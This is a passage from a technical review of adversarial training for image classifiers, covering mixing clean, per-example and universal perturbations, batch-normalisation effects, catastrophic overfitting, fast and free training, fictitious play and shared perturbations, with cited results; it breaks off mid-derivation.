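Some methods choose between clean and perturbed examples at random instead of weighting their losses. In *RobMedNAS*, a study of networks that synthesise medical images, a random draw decides whether each training image enters the loss clean or with an FGSM perturbation. On average, this is the same as a two-term loss with the probabilities as weights. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws a budget at random from zero and $N$ positive values, where zero has probability $M/(M+N)$. With four positive budgets, for example, a fifth of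 the draws are clean when $M = 1$ and a third when $M = 2$. On CIFAR-10, moving from $M = 1$ to $M = 2$ raised a ResNet-18's accuracy at a budget of 8 from 43.5% to 44.9%, but lowered a larger network's from 48.3% to 46.6%. A little more clean data doesn't seem to have a consistent effect on robustness at that budget.

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, took the average PGD loss over a quarter of each batch and added $\lambda$ times the average clean loss over the whole batch. Their results on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on which quarter they perturbed:

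| Images perturbed in each batch | Clean accuracy | Under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| A random quarter | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| A quarter, favouring images near a decision boundary | 79.3% | 40.3% |

Perturbing a random quarter of the images did worse than full PGD training even on clean images, so perturbing fewer images does not necessarily make training milder. Favouring images near the boundary cut training time by only 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes, even though it attacked a quarter as many images.

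### One three-part training step

With all three terms, one step on a batch of $m$ images might look like this:

```
given: weights w, universal perturbation δ from the last step,
       images x_1 ... x_m with labels y_1 ... y_m

1. for each i: run PGD on L(w, x_i + δ_i, y_i) within ε_p to get δ_i
2. move δ uphill on the average of L(w, x_i + δ, y_i),
   then project it back into ε_u
3. freeze δ and every δ_i
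4. pass all 3m images through the network as one batch:
       x_i,   x_i + δ_i,   x_i + δ      (clipped to the pixel range)
5. J = λ_c · mean clean loss
     + λ_p · mean per-example loss
     + λ_u · mean universal loss
6. w = w − (step size) · gradient of J with respect to w
```

The second line updates an existing perturbation because recomputing it from scratch would be too slow. Precomputing a perturbation and keeping it fixed brings only marginal gains, according to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021).

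This version adds perturbed copies, so every image appears three times. Kurakin's team instead replaced clean images with perturbed ones, which keeps the batch at its original size. Take a batch of 30, seven steps of PGD and one step on the universal perturbation, and count each forward and backward pass on one image as one unit of work:

| | PGD | Universal step | Weight update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
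| Add copies (30 + 30 + 30) | 210 | 30 | 90 | 330 |
| Replace (10 + 10 + 10) | 70 | 10 | 30 | 110 |

Adding perturbed copies of every image to the batch takes three times as much computation per step as replacing some of the clean images with perturbed ones, so the developer can take three times as many steps with replacement for the same computation. If the groups are random and the perturbations equally good, both versions give the same gradient on average, but replacement gives a noisier one because each term is averaged over fewer images. Replacement also lets the group sizes set the weights. For weights of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the developer can take the plain average of the loss over a batch of 16 clean, 8 per-example and 8 universal images.

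*Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) enlarges the batch further. It makes several copies of each batch, starts the attack on each copy from a different point, optionally adds the clean batch, and then selects which images to train on. One selection rule drops perturbed images that the network already classifies correctly. Rules like this change the effective mixing weights during training, because the share of images kept depends on how robust the network has become.

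### Why mixed batches matter for batch normalisation

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which during training subtracts each feature's batch mean and divides by its batch standard deviation. At test time, it uses running averages of the means and variances from training. Kurakin and colleagues recommended batch normalisation for adversarial training on ImageNet, but found it important to put clean and perturbed images in the same batch.

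Putting clean and perturbed images in separate batches can shift a batch-normalization layer's outputs between training and test. Suppose a feature has mean 2 on clean images and 5 on perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. If the two kinds of batch alternate in training, the layer centres each batch on its own mean, so a typical image of either kind comes out at 0. The running averages settle at a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 1. The layer uses these averages at test time, so a typical clean image comes out at −1.5 and a typical perturbed one at +1.5, both far from the typical training value of 0.

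In a mixed batch, half clean and half perturbed, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.8. A typical clean image is normalized to −0.83 and a typical perturbed image to +0.83, both in training and at test time.

The running averages depend on how many images of each kind are in the batch, and the mixing weights don't directly affect them. In the three-part step above, two thirds of the images are perturbed even if $\lambda_c$ is 0.9. A developer who expects mostly clean inputs may therefore prefer a mostly clean batch.

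Batch normalisation also makes the per-example maxima depend on one another if the attacks run with batch statistics, because changing one image alters the normalised features of all the others. Freezing the statistics while the attacks run restores independence. Another option is to give each kind of perturbation its own normalisation layers, as *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) does for video classifiers. However, the kind of input is unknown at test time, so the system needs some way to choose which layers to use.

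### Averaging over attacks or training on the worst

A weighted sum trains on every attack at once. The alternative is to train on only the attack that gives the highest loss for each image. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares the two methods on three kinds of per-example attack: those that limit the largest pixel change, those that limit the sum of all pixel changes, and small rotations and shifts of the image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may pick the more harmful of two attacks for each image.

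| Training | Largest change or total change | Largest change or rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest-change attack only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Average of both | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Worst of both | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on both attacks clearly helps. The choice between average and worst matters much less, and the table doesn't show which is better, because with 1,000 test images the sampling error on each figure is about 1.5 percentage points. The results may be similar partly because, as Tramèr and Boneh observed, most images were robust to both attacks or to neither.

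In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) found that both rules balanced the attacks unpredictably from one dataset to another, and could leave a network very robust to one attack and weak against another. Both rules run each attack to completion separately. The researchers' method, multi steepest descent, tries one step of every attack from the current point, keeps the step that raises the loss most, and repeats. Against three attacks at once, it reached 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for the earlier rules, and 58.4% on MNIST, compared with at most 42.1%.

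The computation needed for the simple rules grows in proportion to the number of attacks. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes a variant that needs less computation because it picks one attack at random at each step. In expectation, this is the same as averaging.

With clean, per-example and universal images, the worst-of rule has an odd consequence. If both budgets equal $\varepsilon$, then for every image

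$$\max\Big\{L(w, x_i, y_i),\;\; L(w, x_i+\delta, y_i),\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(w, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)\Big\} \;=\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(w, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

by the same argument that ordered the three risks. Worst-of training on all three kinds is then just per-example training. If the universal perturbation wins on some image, PGD has missed the maximum there, and the universal perturbation merely serves as one more candidate for the per-example attack.

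A universal term can therefore influence training in two ways. It can have its own weight in a sum, so that it contributes to the gradient even when its loss is lower, or it can have a larger budget, so that the per-example attacker cannot copy it. Pérolat's team used $\varepsilon = 16$ on CIFAR-10 and found, to their surprise, that the half-and-half baseline gave no robustness to universal perturbations of this size. They attributed the result to how large the perturbations were.

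Even then, the objective does not cover every attack. A universal pattern of size 10 plus a per-example change of size 2 can alter a pixel by 12, which is outside both budgets. Tramèr and Boneh measured a similar effect with pixel changes and rotations. Accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one, and it fell to 56.0% when the attacker could blend them.

### How the rule changes the preferred network

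Suppose training produces two candidate networks with these average losses, at equal budgets:

| | Clean | Per-example | Universal | Equal weights | Weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | Worst-of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.575 | 1.4 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.650 | 1.0 |

A and B tie under equal weights. Putting half the weight on clean images favours A, and the worst-of rule favours B. In general, A wins when $0.4\lambda_p < 0.3\lambda_c + 0.1\lambda_u$. With no universal term, A wins when the per-example weight is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

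The three losses can also have unequal influence when their weights are equal. In A, the per-example loss then makes up two thirds of the total because it is the largest of the three.

A larger universal budget can reverse the worst-of result. If the universal losses rose to 0.9 for A and 1.6 for B, the largest average loss would be 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, so A would have the lower worst-of loss. Once the budgets differ, it also matters whether the developer takes the worst attack for each image or the worst of the averages. Suppose two images have per-example losses of 1.0 and 2.0 and universal losses of 1.6 and 1.2. The per-example average is 1.5 and the universal average is 1.4, so the worst average is 1.5. The worst losses on the two images are 1.6 and 2.0, which average 1.8.

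### Studies that train on all three kinds

Training one network on clean, per-example and universal batches together appears to be very rare. Published work on images, speech, radio signals and medical scans typically uses one or two of the three.

Pérolat and colleagues used all three kinds of batch, but in different networks. Their comparison network trained on clean and per-example images, while their own method trained on clean images and a growing collection of past universal perturbations. Their formula gives the oldest data the most weight. After ten rounds, clean images have 36% of the total weight, and the newest perturbation has less than 1%. The method gave better accuracy under universal attack than ordinary or half-and-half training, and its accuracy on clean images was between theirs.

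Radio research includes both two-term and one-term training. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021), the defender trains for one epoch (a full pass through the data), computes universal perturbations against the resulting network, and adds the perturbed signals to the clean training set. *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022) uses only per-example perturbations. Its network predicts how much power a base station should send to each user, and the attack alters the users' positions. The speech study *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020) also uses no universal perturbation and generates new perturbations from each batch.

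*Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* reports retraining on universal perturbations. Five rounds of retraining cut the fooling ratio from 70.2% to 13.1% on retinal scans, but only from 81.7% to 46.7% on chest X-rays, and left accuracy on clean images unchanged. After retraining, the attack still made the network label about 40% of healthy eyes as diseased. *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases from chest X-ray* reports a similar experiment, in which clean accuracy stayed at about 90%.

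None of these experiments varies $\lambda_u$ while keeping a per-example term in the loss, so they can't show whether adding universal perturbations improves on a well-tuned mixture of clean and per-example images.

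## How are attacks regenerated while the network changes?

Every weight update changes which perturbations do the most damage, so a developer who trains against an attack has to keep recomputing it. This takes most of the compute used in adversarial training, and researchers have tried many ways to do it with less without making the attack too weak to be useful.

### Why fixed perturbations fail

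If a developer computes one universal perturbation and adds it to images throughout training, the network can learn to cancel that perturbation while remaining vulnerable to others. For example, if a linear classifier of two-pixel images is trained with the fixed perturbation (8, 8), it can settle on the weights (1, −1), which cancel the perturbation because 8 − 8 = 0. With these weights, the perturbation (8, −8) shifts the score by 16, the largest shift possible within the perturbation budget.

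A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. A linear classifier can cancel one fixed pattern by satisfying a single linear constraint on its weights, and ten patterns by satisfying ten, which leaves thousands of directions open to attack. Deep networks have more freedom than linear classifiers, so the problem is presumably at least as bad for them. Mummadi and colleagues thought this kind of overfitting to fixed patterns probably explained why early defences against universal perturbations had achieved so little.

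### The cost of the inner loop

Per-example adversarial training avoids the problem by generating new perturbations for every batch, which takes a lot of computation. One pass means running a batch forward through the network and backpropagating. PGD with $K$ steps needs $K$ passes to build the perturbations and one more to update the weights, so each training step takes $K + 1$ passes. The passes must run one after another because each PGD step starts from the result of the previous one.

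Shafahi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 80,000 steps, which takes 80,000 passes with ordinary training, 160,000 with FGSM, and 640,000 with seven-step PGD. PGD therefore takes four times as many passes as FGSM, which matches the difference in computation that they reported.

### Free and fast adversarial training

A single backpropagation pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the input. PGD training uses only one of them in each pass. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi's team published in 2019 as an extension of their work on universal perturbations, uses both. It replays each batch $m$ times. After every pass, it updates the weights to lower the loss and updates each $\delta_i$, starting from its value in the previous replay, to raise the loss.

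With eight replays, a batch takes eight passes and yields eight weight updates. Seven-step PGD also takes eight passes but yields only one update. If the developer cuts the number of epochs by a factor of eight, the run takes about as much compute as ordinary training.

Wu and colleagues describe the robustness from free training as comparable to that from PGD training. *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Pan, Li and Yao, 2024) later reported lower accuracy for free training on CIFAR-10, 42.2% against 48.7% for PGD training, under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

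Fast adversarial training, which Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced in 2020, takes a single FGSM step from a random point inside the budget. It needs two passes per batch, a quarter of the number that seven-step PGD needs. Without the random start, FGSM training gives no robustness to PGD. The kind of random start also matters. Fast training draws each pixel's starting value from the whole allowed range, whereas an earlier version moved each pixel up or down by the same fixed amount before the FGSM step. Shafahi's team found that a network trained with the earlier version was 96.1% accurate under the attack used in training and 0.0% under 20-step PGD.

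### Catastrophic overfitting

Even with the better random start, one-step training can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD rises for many epochs and then suddenly drops to almost nothing. In Pan's experiments on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of fast training under ten-step PGD fell from 52.2% at its best epoch to 3.8% at the last. Accuracy on clean images meanwhile rose from 76.1% to 88.7%, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have thought training was going well.

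A common explanation is that the network becomes robust to the one-step attack by bending the loss. Take an image whose loss changes as follows along the FGSM direction:

| Distance moved | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A single FGSM step of 8 lands where the loss is 0.1, lower than on the clean image, while PGD with steps of 2 reaches the loss peak at 4. Training on the FGSM example then does nothing to lower the loss at the peak, and weight updates can keep raising it.

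Several methods address this curvature. GradAlign adds a penalty when the loss is far from linear around an image. N-FGSM starts from stronger noise and doesn't clip the result to the budget. Wu and colleagues report that it matches GradAlign and runs three times as fast. Another method varies the step length by checking several points along the FGSM direction and training on the nearest one that the network misclassifies. The table gives Pan's results for several methods on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8$, averaged over three runs. The best epoch is the one with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

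| Training method | Clean, best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.3% | 48.7% | 48.9% |
| Free, 8 replays | 80.4% | 42.2% | 41.2% |
| Fast, random start | 76.1% | 46.1% | 0.0% |
| One step of variable length | 83.9% | 38.6% | 37.0% |
| GradAlign | 80.6% | 48.5% | 48.0% |
| One step from the image's past perturbations | 79.3% | 49.0% | 48.8% |
| One step from a universal perturbation | 79.3% | 48.7% | 48.5% |

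GradAlign doesn't always work. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the accuracy under AutoAttack of a network trained with GradAlign fell from 16.1% at the best epoch to 0.0% at the last.

### Starting from a universal perturbation

The methods in the last two rows of the table start the one-step attack from a perturbation that already does some harm. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, started from perturbations computed for the same image in earlier epochs. They also penalised new perturbations that ended up far from the starting point. This adds no passes, but the developer has to store a perturbation for every training image, which is about 154 million numbers for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

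Pan's team noticed that these stored perturbations were less specific to the image than they seemed. Developers usually crop and flip training images at random, so an image rarely looks exactly the same in two epochs, and a perturbation that accumulates over many epochs has to work on all of these versions. To check this, the team moved perturbations from original images to altered copies. Those from FGSM and PGD became much less effective, while the accumulated ones worked about as well on the copies as on the originals, which in effect made each a universal perturbation for a single image and its variants.

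If so, many images might be able to share one starting point. Pan and colleagues kept a single $\delta$ for the whole training set and updated it after each attack:

$$m \leftarrow 0.3\,m + \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x+\delta, y)\big), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m)\big)$$

Here $m$ is a running sum of gradient signs that gives older signs progressively less weight. The network still trains on per-example perturbations, each computed with one FGSM step starting at $x + \delta$. The universal perturbation only helps to find them.

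On CIFAR-10, this was about as robust as PGD training under AutoAttack and 3.6 times as fast. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 18.1%, compared with 16.0% for PGD training and 17.6% when each image had its own stored starting perturbation. Robustness did not collapse on any of the three datasets the team tried. Versions with one starting perturbation per class, or with a few dozen to a few hundred chosen by image features, did slightly better in most cases.

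The universal start may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also penalises differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and after the attack, and PGD training had no such penalty. Jia's method used the same penalty, which makes it a fairer comparison, and the two methods perform nearly equally on CIFAR-10. The clearest gain is in memory, because the developer stores 3,072 extra numbers instead of 154 million.

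### Attacking fewer images, or attacking in advance

Ye and colleagues ran PGD on only a quarter of each batch, favouring images with a small margin, which is the difference between the network's score for the true class and its highest score for any other class. An image's chance of being picked was inversely proportional to the size of its margin, so an image with a margin of 0.5 was four times as likely to be picked as one with a margin of 2. They picked images at random for the first two epochs, because margins mean little before the network has learned anything.

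They also tried selecting images whose weight gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the batch average. This gave 32.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD, only slightly better than random selection and well below selection by margin.

The 22% saving in training time was smaller than expected from the number of passes. Ten-step PGD on every image takes 11 passes per image. Attacking a quarter of the images takes, on average, 2.5 passes per image for the attack and 1.25 for the weight update, plus a forward run to measure margins. That should cut computation by more than half. Graphics processors are less efficient on small batches, which may explain part of the difference. Ye's team describes the time saving as nearly twofold, which is inconsistent with their own figures.

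In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the attack before the final classifier. Their attack is a generator, a second network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it in one forward pass. To keep the generator from specialising in one classifier, they gave the classifier it was attacking new random weights at the start of each epoch and kept them frozen until the next. After ten epochs they froze the generator and used it to perturb the final classifier's training images. They call this a universal transformation because they use the same generator for every image and every classifier, but each image gets a different perturbation.

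| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% | 10 h 43 min |
| Generator, random erasing and AugMix | 92.3% | 54.6% | 48.8% | 6 h 59 min |
| Generator and RandAugment | 91.4% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 2 h 2 min |

Random erasing, AugMix and RandAugment are ordinary ways to vary training images without an attack. The generator alone gave 25.1% under PGD, which means that much of the robustness in the table depends on the combination.

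These numbers need caution. The PGD-trained network appears to be more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack. The same generator-trained network scores 48.8% under PGD in one of the paper's tables and 51.2% in another. For a network trained with RandAugment and no generator, softening the labels, which gives the wrong classes a small share of the probability, raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.4% to 43.5%. Such a large gain from changing the labels suggests the attacks may have failed for reasons other than real robustness. Wang's team did not test with AutoAttack, which would have been a better check. Even under PGD, the frozen generator's best result was about 19 points below that of regenerating the attack for every batch.

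### A bank of universal perturbations

Regeneration is harder for universal perturbations because a good one depends on thousands of images. The original defence by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore used a bank of perturbations computed in advance. Mummadi's team reconstructed it on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Compute ten universal perturbations against the current network with the DeepFool-based solver, using 10,000 training images.
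2. Train for five epochs, giving equal weight to clean and perturbed images. Draw a perturbation from the bank at random each time.
3. Discard the bank, compute a new one against the updated network, and repeat.

They ran this cycle five times. It averaged 3,118 seconds per epoch, compared with 189 for four-step PGD training, because the solver attacks one image at a time. For every level of robustness to universal perturbations that the bank achieved, some PGD-trained network was at least as robust and had higher clean accuracy.

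Between refreshes, the bank has the same weakness as the two-pixel example. The network has five epochs to adapt to the same ten patterns, and the loss does not include new patterns that would now work against it.

### Fictitious play

Replacing the old perturbations with new ones could make training cycle indefinitely. In the two-pixel example, the weights (1, −1) cancel (8, 8) but not (8, −8). If the developer now trains only against (8, −8), the weights can move to (1, 1), which cancel (8, −8) but are vulnerable to (8, 8) again.

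Pérolat and colleagues borrowed a remedy from game theory. In fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. With $\delta_0 = 0$, round $n$ of the game between attacker and network is

$$\delta_n = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{E}\big[L(w_j, x+\delta, y)\big], \qquad w_n = \arg\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{E}\big[L(w, x+\delta_j, y)\big]$$

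The attacker looks for one perturbation that works against all past networks, and the defender looks for one network that withstands all past perturbations. In the exact algorithm, the defender finally classifies each image with a network drawn at random from the whole history. That would mean keeping every network in memory, so Pérolat's team made do with a single network and a simpler loop:

1. Train the network for $K$ weight updates on clean images and all stored perturbations.
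2. Compute a new universal perturbation against the current network, using gradient steps on batches.
3. Store it and return to the first step.

Storing the perturbations takes little space because each is the size of one image. The simplified attacker targets only the latest network, so the guarantees of the exact algorithm no longer apply. Those guarantees would be doubtful for neural networks anyway, since neither side can find its best response.

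For CIFAR-10, the team lists 10,000 weight updates per round with batches of 256, and 20,000 perturbation updates with batches of 100. Training the network therefore takes 2.56 million image passes per round and renewing the attack takes 2 million, so the attack adds about 78% to the computation. A round lasts about 50 epochs, so the network trains for a long time without facing a new perturbation.

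Mummadi's team measured a much longer time, 3,840 seconds per epoch, but they had changed the algorithm to compute a new perturbation every epoch with the slow DeepFool-based solver on the whole training set. Their timing is therefore weak evidence of how long the original version takes. They found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness similar to the published one, with less robustness than PGD training at the same clean accuracy.

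### A faster universal attack

Shafahi and colleagues replaced the DeepFool-based solver with gradient steps on a capped loss. For fixed weights, their attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \min\big\{L(w, x_i+\delta, y_i),\, \beta\big\}$$

For each batch, the attacker averages the gradient over the images, moves $\delta$ one step along its sign, and clips $\delta$ to the budget.

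As described earlier, the cap $\beta$ stops a few badly misclassified images from dominating the average. The gradient shows how it does so. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the true class. Lowering the network's score for the true class by a small amount raises the loss at a rate of $1 - p$. This rate is a measure of how strongly an image influences the next step of the attack:

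| Probability of true class | Loss | Influence, no cap | Influence, cap of 9 | Influence, cap of 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Without a cap on the loss, an image that the network misclassifies with great confidence has ten times as much influence as one it classifies correctly with 90% confidence. Once an image's loss exceeds the cap, its influence drops to zero.

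Shafahi's team found that capping each image's loss at 9 made the attack on Inception-V3, an ImageNet network, more successful than leaving the loss uncapped. Mummadi's team used a much lower cap, $-\ln 0.2$ or about 1.61, so an image stops influencing the perturbation once the probability of its true class falls below 20%.

The new attack was faster and stronger than the old solver when each made ten passes through the same 5,000 ImageNet training images with a budget of 10.

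| | InceptionV1 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, no attack | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Validation accuracy, DeepFool-based solver | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Validation accuracy, batch gradient attack | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time, DeepFool-based solver | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, batch gradient attack | 482 s | 953 s |

The speed-up is about 20-fold on InceptionV1 and 6-fold on VGG16. The attack still needs a reasonable number of images, and on Inception-V3 it became much stronger once the attacker had more training images than classes.

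### Updating the perturbation along with the weights

Even 482 seconds is far too long to spend computing a universal perturbation for every batch. Training on ImageNet for 90 epochs with batches of 256, as Shafahi's team did, takes about 450,000 weight updates, so computing a new perturbation for each would take nearly seven years. Pérolat's team had concluded that universal adversarial training was infeasible this way.

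Shafahi and colleagues avoided the problem by never starting again from scratch. They carried one perturbation through the whole of training and improved it a little with each batch. Their alternating algorithm has two updates:

1. Add $\delta$ to every image in the batch, compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to $w$, and update $w$.
2. Run the same perturbed batch through the updated network, compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to $\delta$, and set $\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\text{gradient})\big)$.

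Each batch takes two passes, so training costs about twice as much as ordinary training, however many steps a full universal attack would need.

The update rule for $\delta$ has a large effect. The sign rule above moves every entry by the full budget, so with $\varepsilon = 8$ an entry can go from −8 to +8 in two batches. The team also tried plain gradient steps, whose size depends on the size of the gradient, and compared accuracy just before and just after each update of $\delta$. With the sign rule, accuracy dropped visibly after the update. With plain gradient steps, the difference was too small to see on a plot, and the trained network was more vulnerable to universal attack. A perturbation that barely changes has the same weakness as a fixed one.

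A simultaneous version halves the cost again. One backward pass on the perturbed batch gives the gradients for both $w$ and $\delta$, and the developer updates both at once. Training then takes one pass per batch, almost the same as ordinary training. Shafahi's team reasoned that the order of the updates should matter little for a perturbation that doesn't depend on particular images. In practice the saving had a price:

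| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, universal attack | ImageNet AlexNet, clean | ImageNet AlexNet, universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Alternating updates | 93.5% | 91.8% | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Simultaneous updates | 93.5% | 86.1% | 48.4% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under universal attack fell by 5.7 points, which may be acceptable for half the computation. On AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, it fell by 13.7 points, a loss of about a third of the alternating version's accuracy.

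### Does the perturbation lag behind the weights?

Mummadi and colleagues questioned whether a universal perturbation that is updated only once per batch changes fast enough to stay effective as the network changes. If it doesn't, the network trains against an outdated attack and may remain vulnerable to a current one. They did not test Shafahi's method, which appeared at about the same time as theirs.

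The final CIFAR-10 evaluation is some evidence against serious lag. Shafahi's team attacked the finished networks with newly computed universal perturbations, and the alternating version's accuracy fell only 1.7 points from its clean level. If the network had learned to resist only outdated perturbations, a new attack should have done much more damage. The method also worked on a larger network, ResNet-101, which was 74.4% accurate under universal attack on ImageNet after universal training and 7.2% after ordinary training.

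But the comparison of the two algorithms suggests that lag can do harm. The alternating version corrects $\delta$ using the weights that the network will have for the next batch, while the simultaneous version uses the weights from before the latest update, so its $\delta$ is always one update behind. The algorithms are otherwise nearly identical, and the delay seems to account for a loss of 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 on AlexNet. That is a surprisingly large effect for a single weight update, and chance may explain part of it, because Shafahi's team gives one figure for each setting, without repeated runs.

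In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reimplemented universal training on CIFAR-10 because the original code was not public. Their version reached 89.8% accuracy under universal attack. They then kept one perturbation for each class and computed all gradients in a single pass, which leaves the perturbations one update behind, as in Shafahi's simultaneous version. Accuracy under universal attack rose to 94.8%, 0.1 points below clean accuracy.

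If the delay were the main obstacle, Benz's method should have suffered from it too. The greater variety of perturbations seems to have mattered more. This evidence is indirect, because class-specific perturbations are also a stronger attack, and training on a stronger attack could compensate for some delay. A direct test would freeze the weights at several points during training, run a full universal attack on each frozen network, and compare the resulting loss with the loss under the $\delta$ then in use. Until someone does this, the best reading is that the delay is a minor problem for alternating updates on CIFAR-10 and probably a real one for simultaneous updates on ImageNet.

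A developer can also avoid the issue by building new perturbations for every batch. Mummadi's team did this by computing each one from a small group of images. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, did it without computing a universal perturbation at all. They observed that universal perturbations make a few neurons dominate the network's deeper layers. To measure this, they converted a layer's outputs $h$ into probabilities and computed their entropy:

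$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(h), \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

For a layer of four neurons, equal probabilities of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39. If one neuron has a probability of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

For each batch, the method takes several gradient steps to find small per-example perturbations that lower the entropy. It then trains on a weighted sum of the losses on the clean and perturbed images. These perturbations replace universal ones, and the method computes them from the current weights, so they stay up to date as the network changes. The inner loop is as long as PGD's, but the method only fine-tunes an existing network, using at most 5% of the training data. Over seven networks, it took an average of 19 minutes on one graphics card.

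Sun's team tested the defence against universal perturbations that aim for one chosen wrong class. On average, the share of images pushed into that class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The defence's weakness is that it relies on an empirical link between low entropy and universal attacks. An attacker who knows about the defence could look for a universal perturbation that keeps the entropy high, which the training does not directly protect against.

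## What lies between one perturbation per example and one for all?

Mummadi and colleagues wanted a perturbation between per-example and universal that PGD could recompute for every batch. Their method, shared adversarial training, divides each batch into groups and gives all the images in a group the same perturbation.

### One perturbation per group

The group size $s$ is called the sharedness, so a batch of $d$ images has $d/s$ groups. With $s = 1$ the method is per-example adversarial training, and with $s = d$ the whole batch shares one perturbation. Mummadi's team used batches of 128 on CIFAR-10, so a sharedness of 64 meant two groups per batch.

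For each group $g$, PGD starts from a random perturbation and repeatedly steps along the sign of the group's average gradient:

$$\delta_g \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_g + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in g} \nabla_x \min\{L(w, x_i+\delta_g, y_i),\, \kappa\}\Big)\Big)$$

$\kappa$ is the cap of 1.61 described earlier. The developer then adds $\delta_g$ to every image in the group and trains on the perturbed batch, usually combining its loss with the clean loss.

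Sharing weakens the attack because the images pull the perturbation in different directions. Take two images of three pixels each, with a budget of 8 and the linear approximation behind FGSM:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Rise in loss, own perturbation | Rise in loss, shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, image A | 0.004 | −0.010 | 0.001 | 0.120 | 0.056 |
| Gradient, image B | −0.006 | −0.002 | 0.003 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
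| Average | −0.001 | −0.006 | 0.002 | 0.104 | 0.072 |

The gradients of the two images have opposite signs at pixel 1, and the shared perturbation follows B's sign because B's gradient is larger there. Sharing leaves the attack on B at full strength but makes the attack on A less than half as strong. If the gradients of different images were unrelated, their average would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{s}$, and a shared perturbation for a group of 64 would raise the loss by only an eighth as much as per-example perturbations. Real gradients have directions in common, so the attack should weaken less than this.

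A perturbation for a small group of images may not be a good universal perturbation, because it can fit those images and fail on others. This is acceptable for training, because the group attack only has to give an upper bound on the universal risk that is tighter than the per-example bound and takes little compute to estimate.

### Why the risk falls as groups grow

For a batch split into groups of size $s$, the group risk is the average over groups of the worst shared loss:

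$$R_s(w) = \frac{s}{d}\sum_{g}\; \max_{\delta \in S}\; \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in g} L(w, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

Suppose that $s$ doubles and that each new group is the union of two old ones. Write $A(\delta)$ and $B(\delta)$ for the average losses on the two halves of a new group. Then

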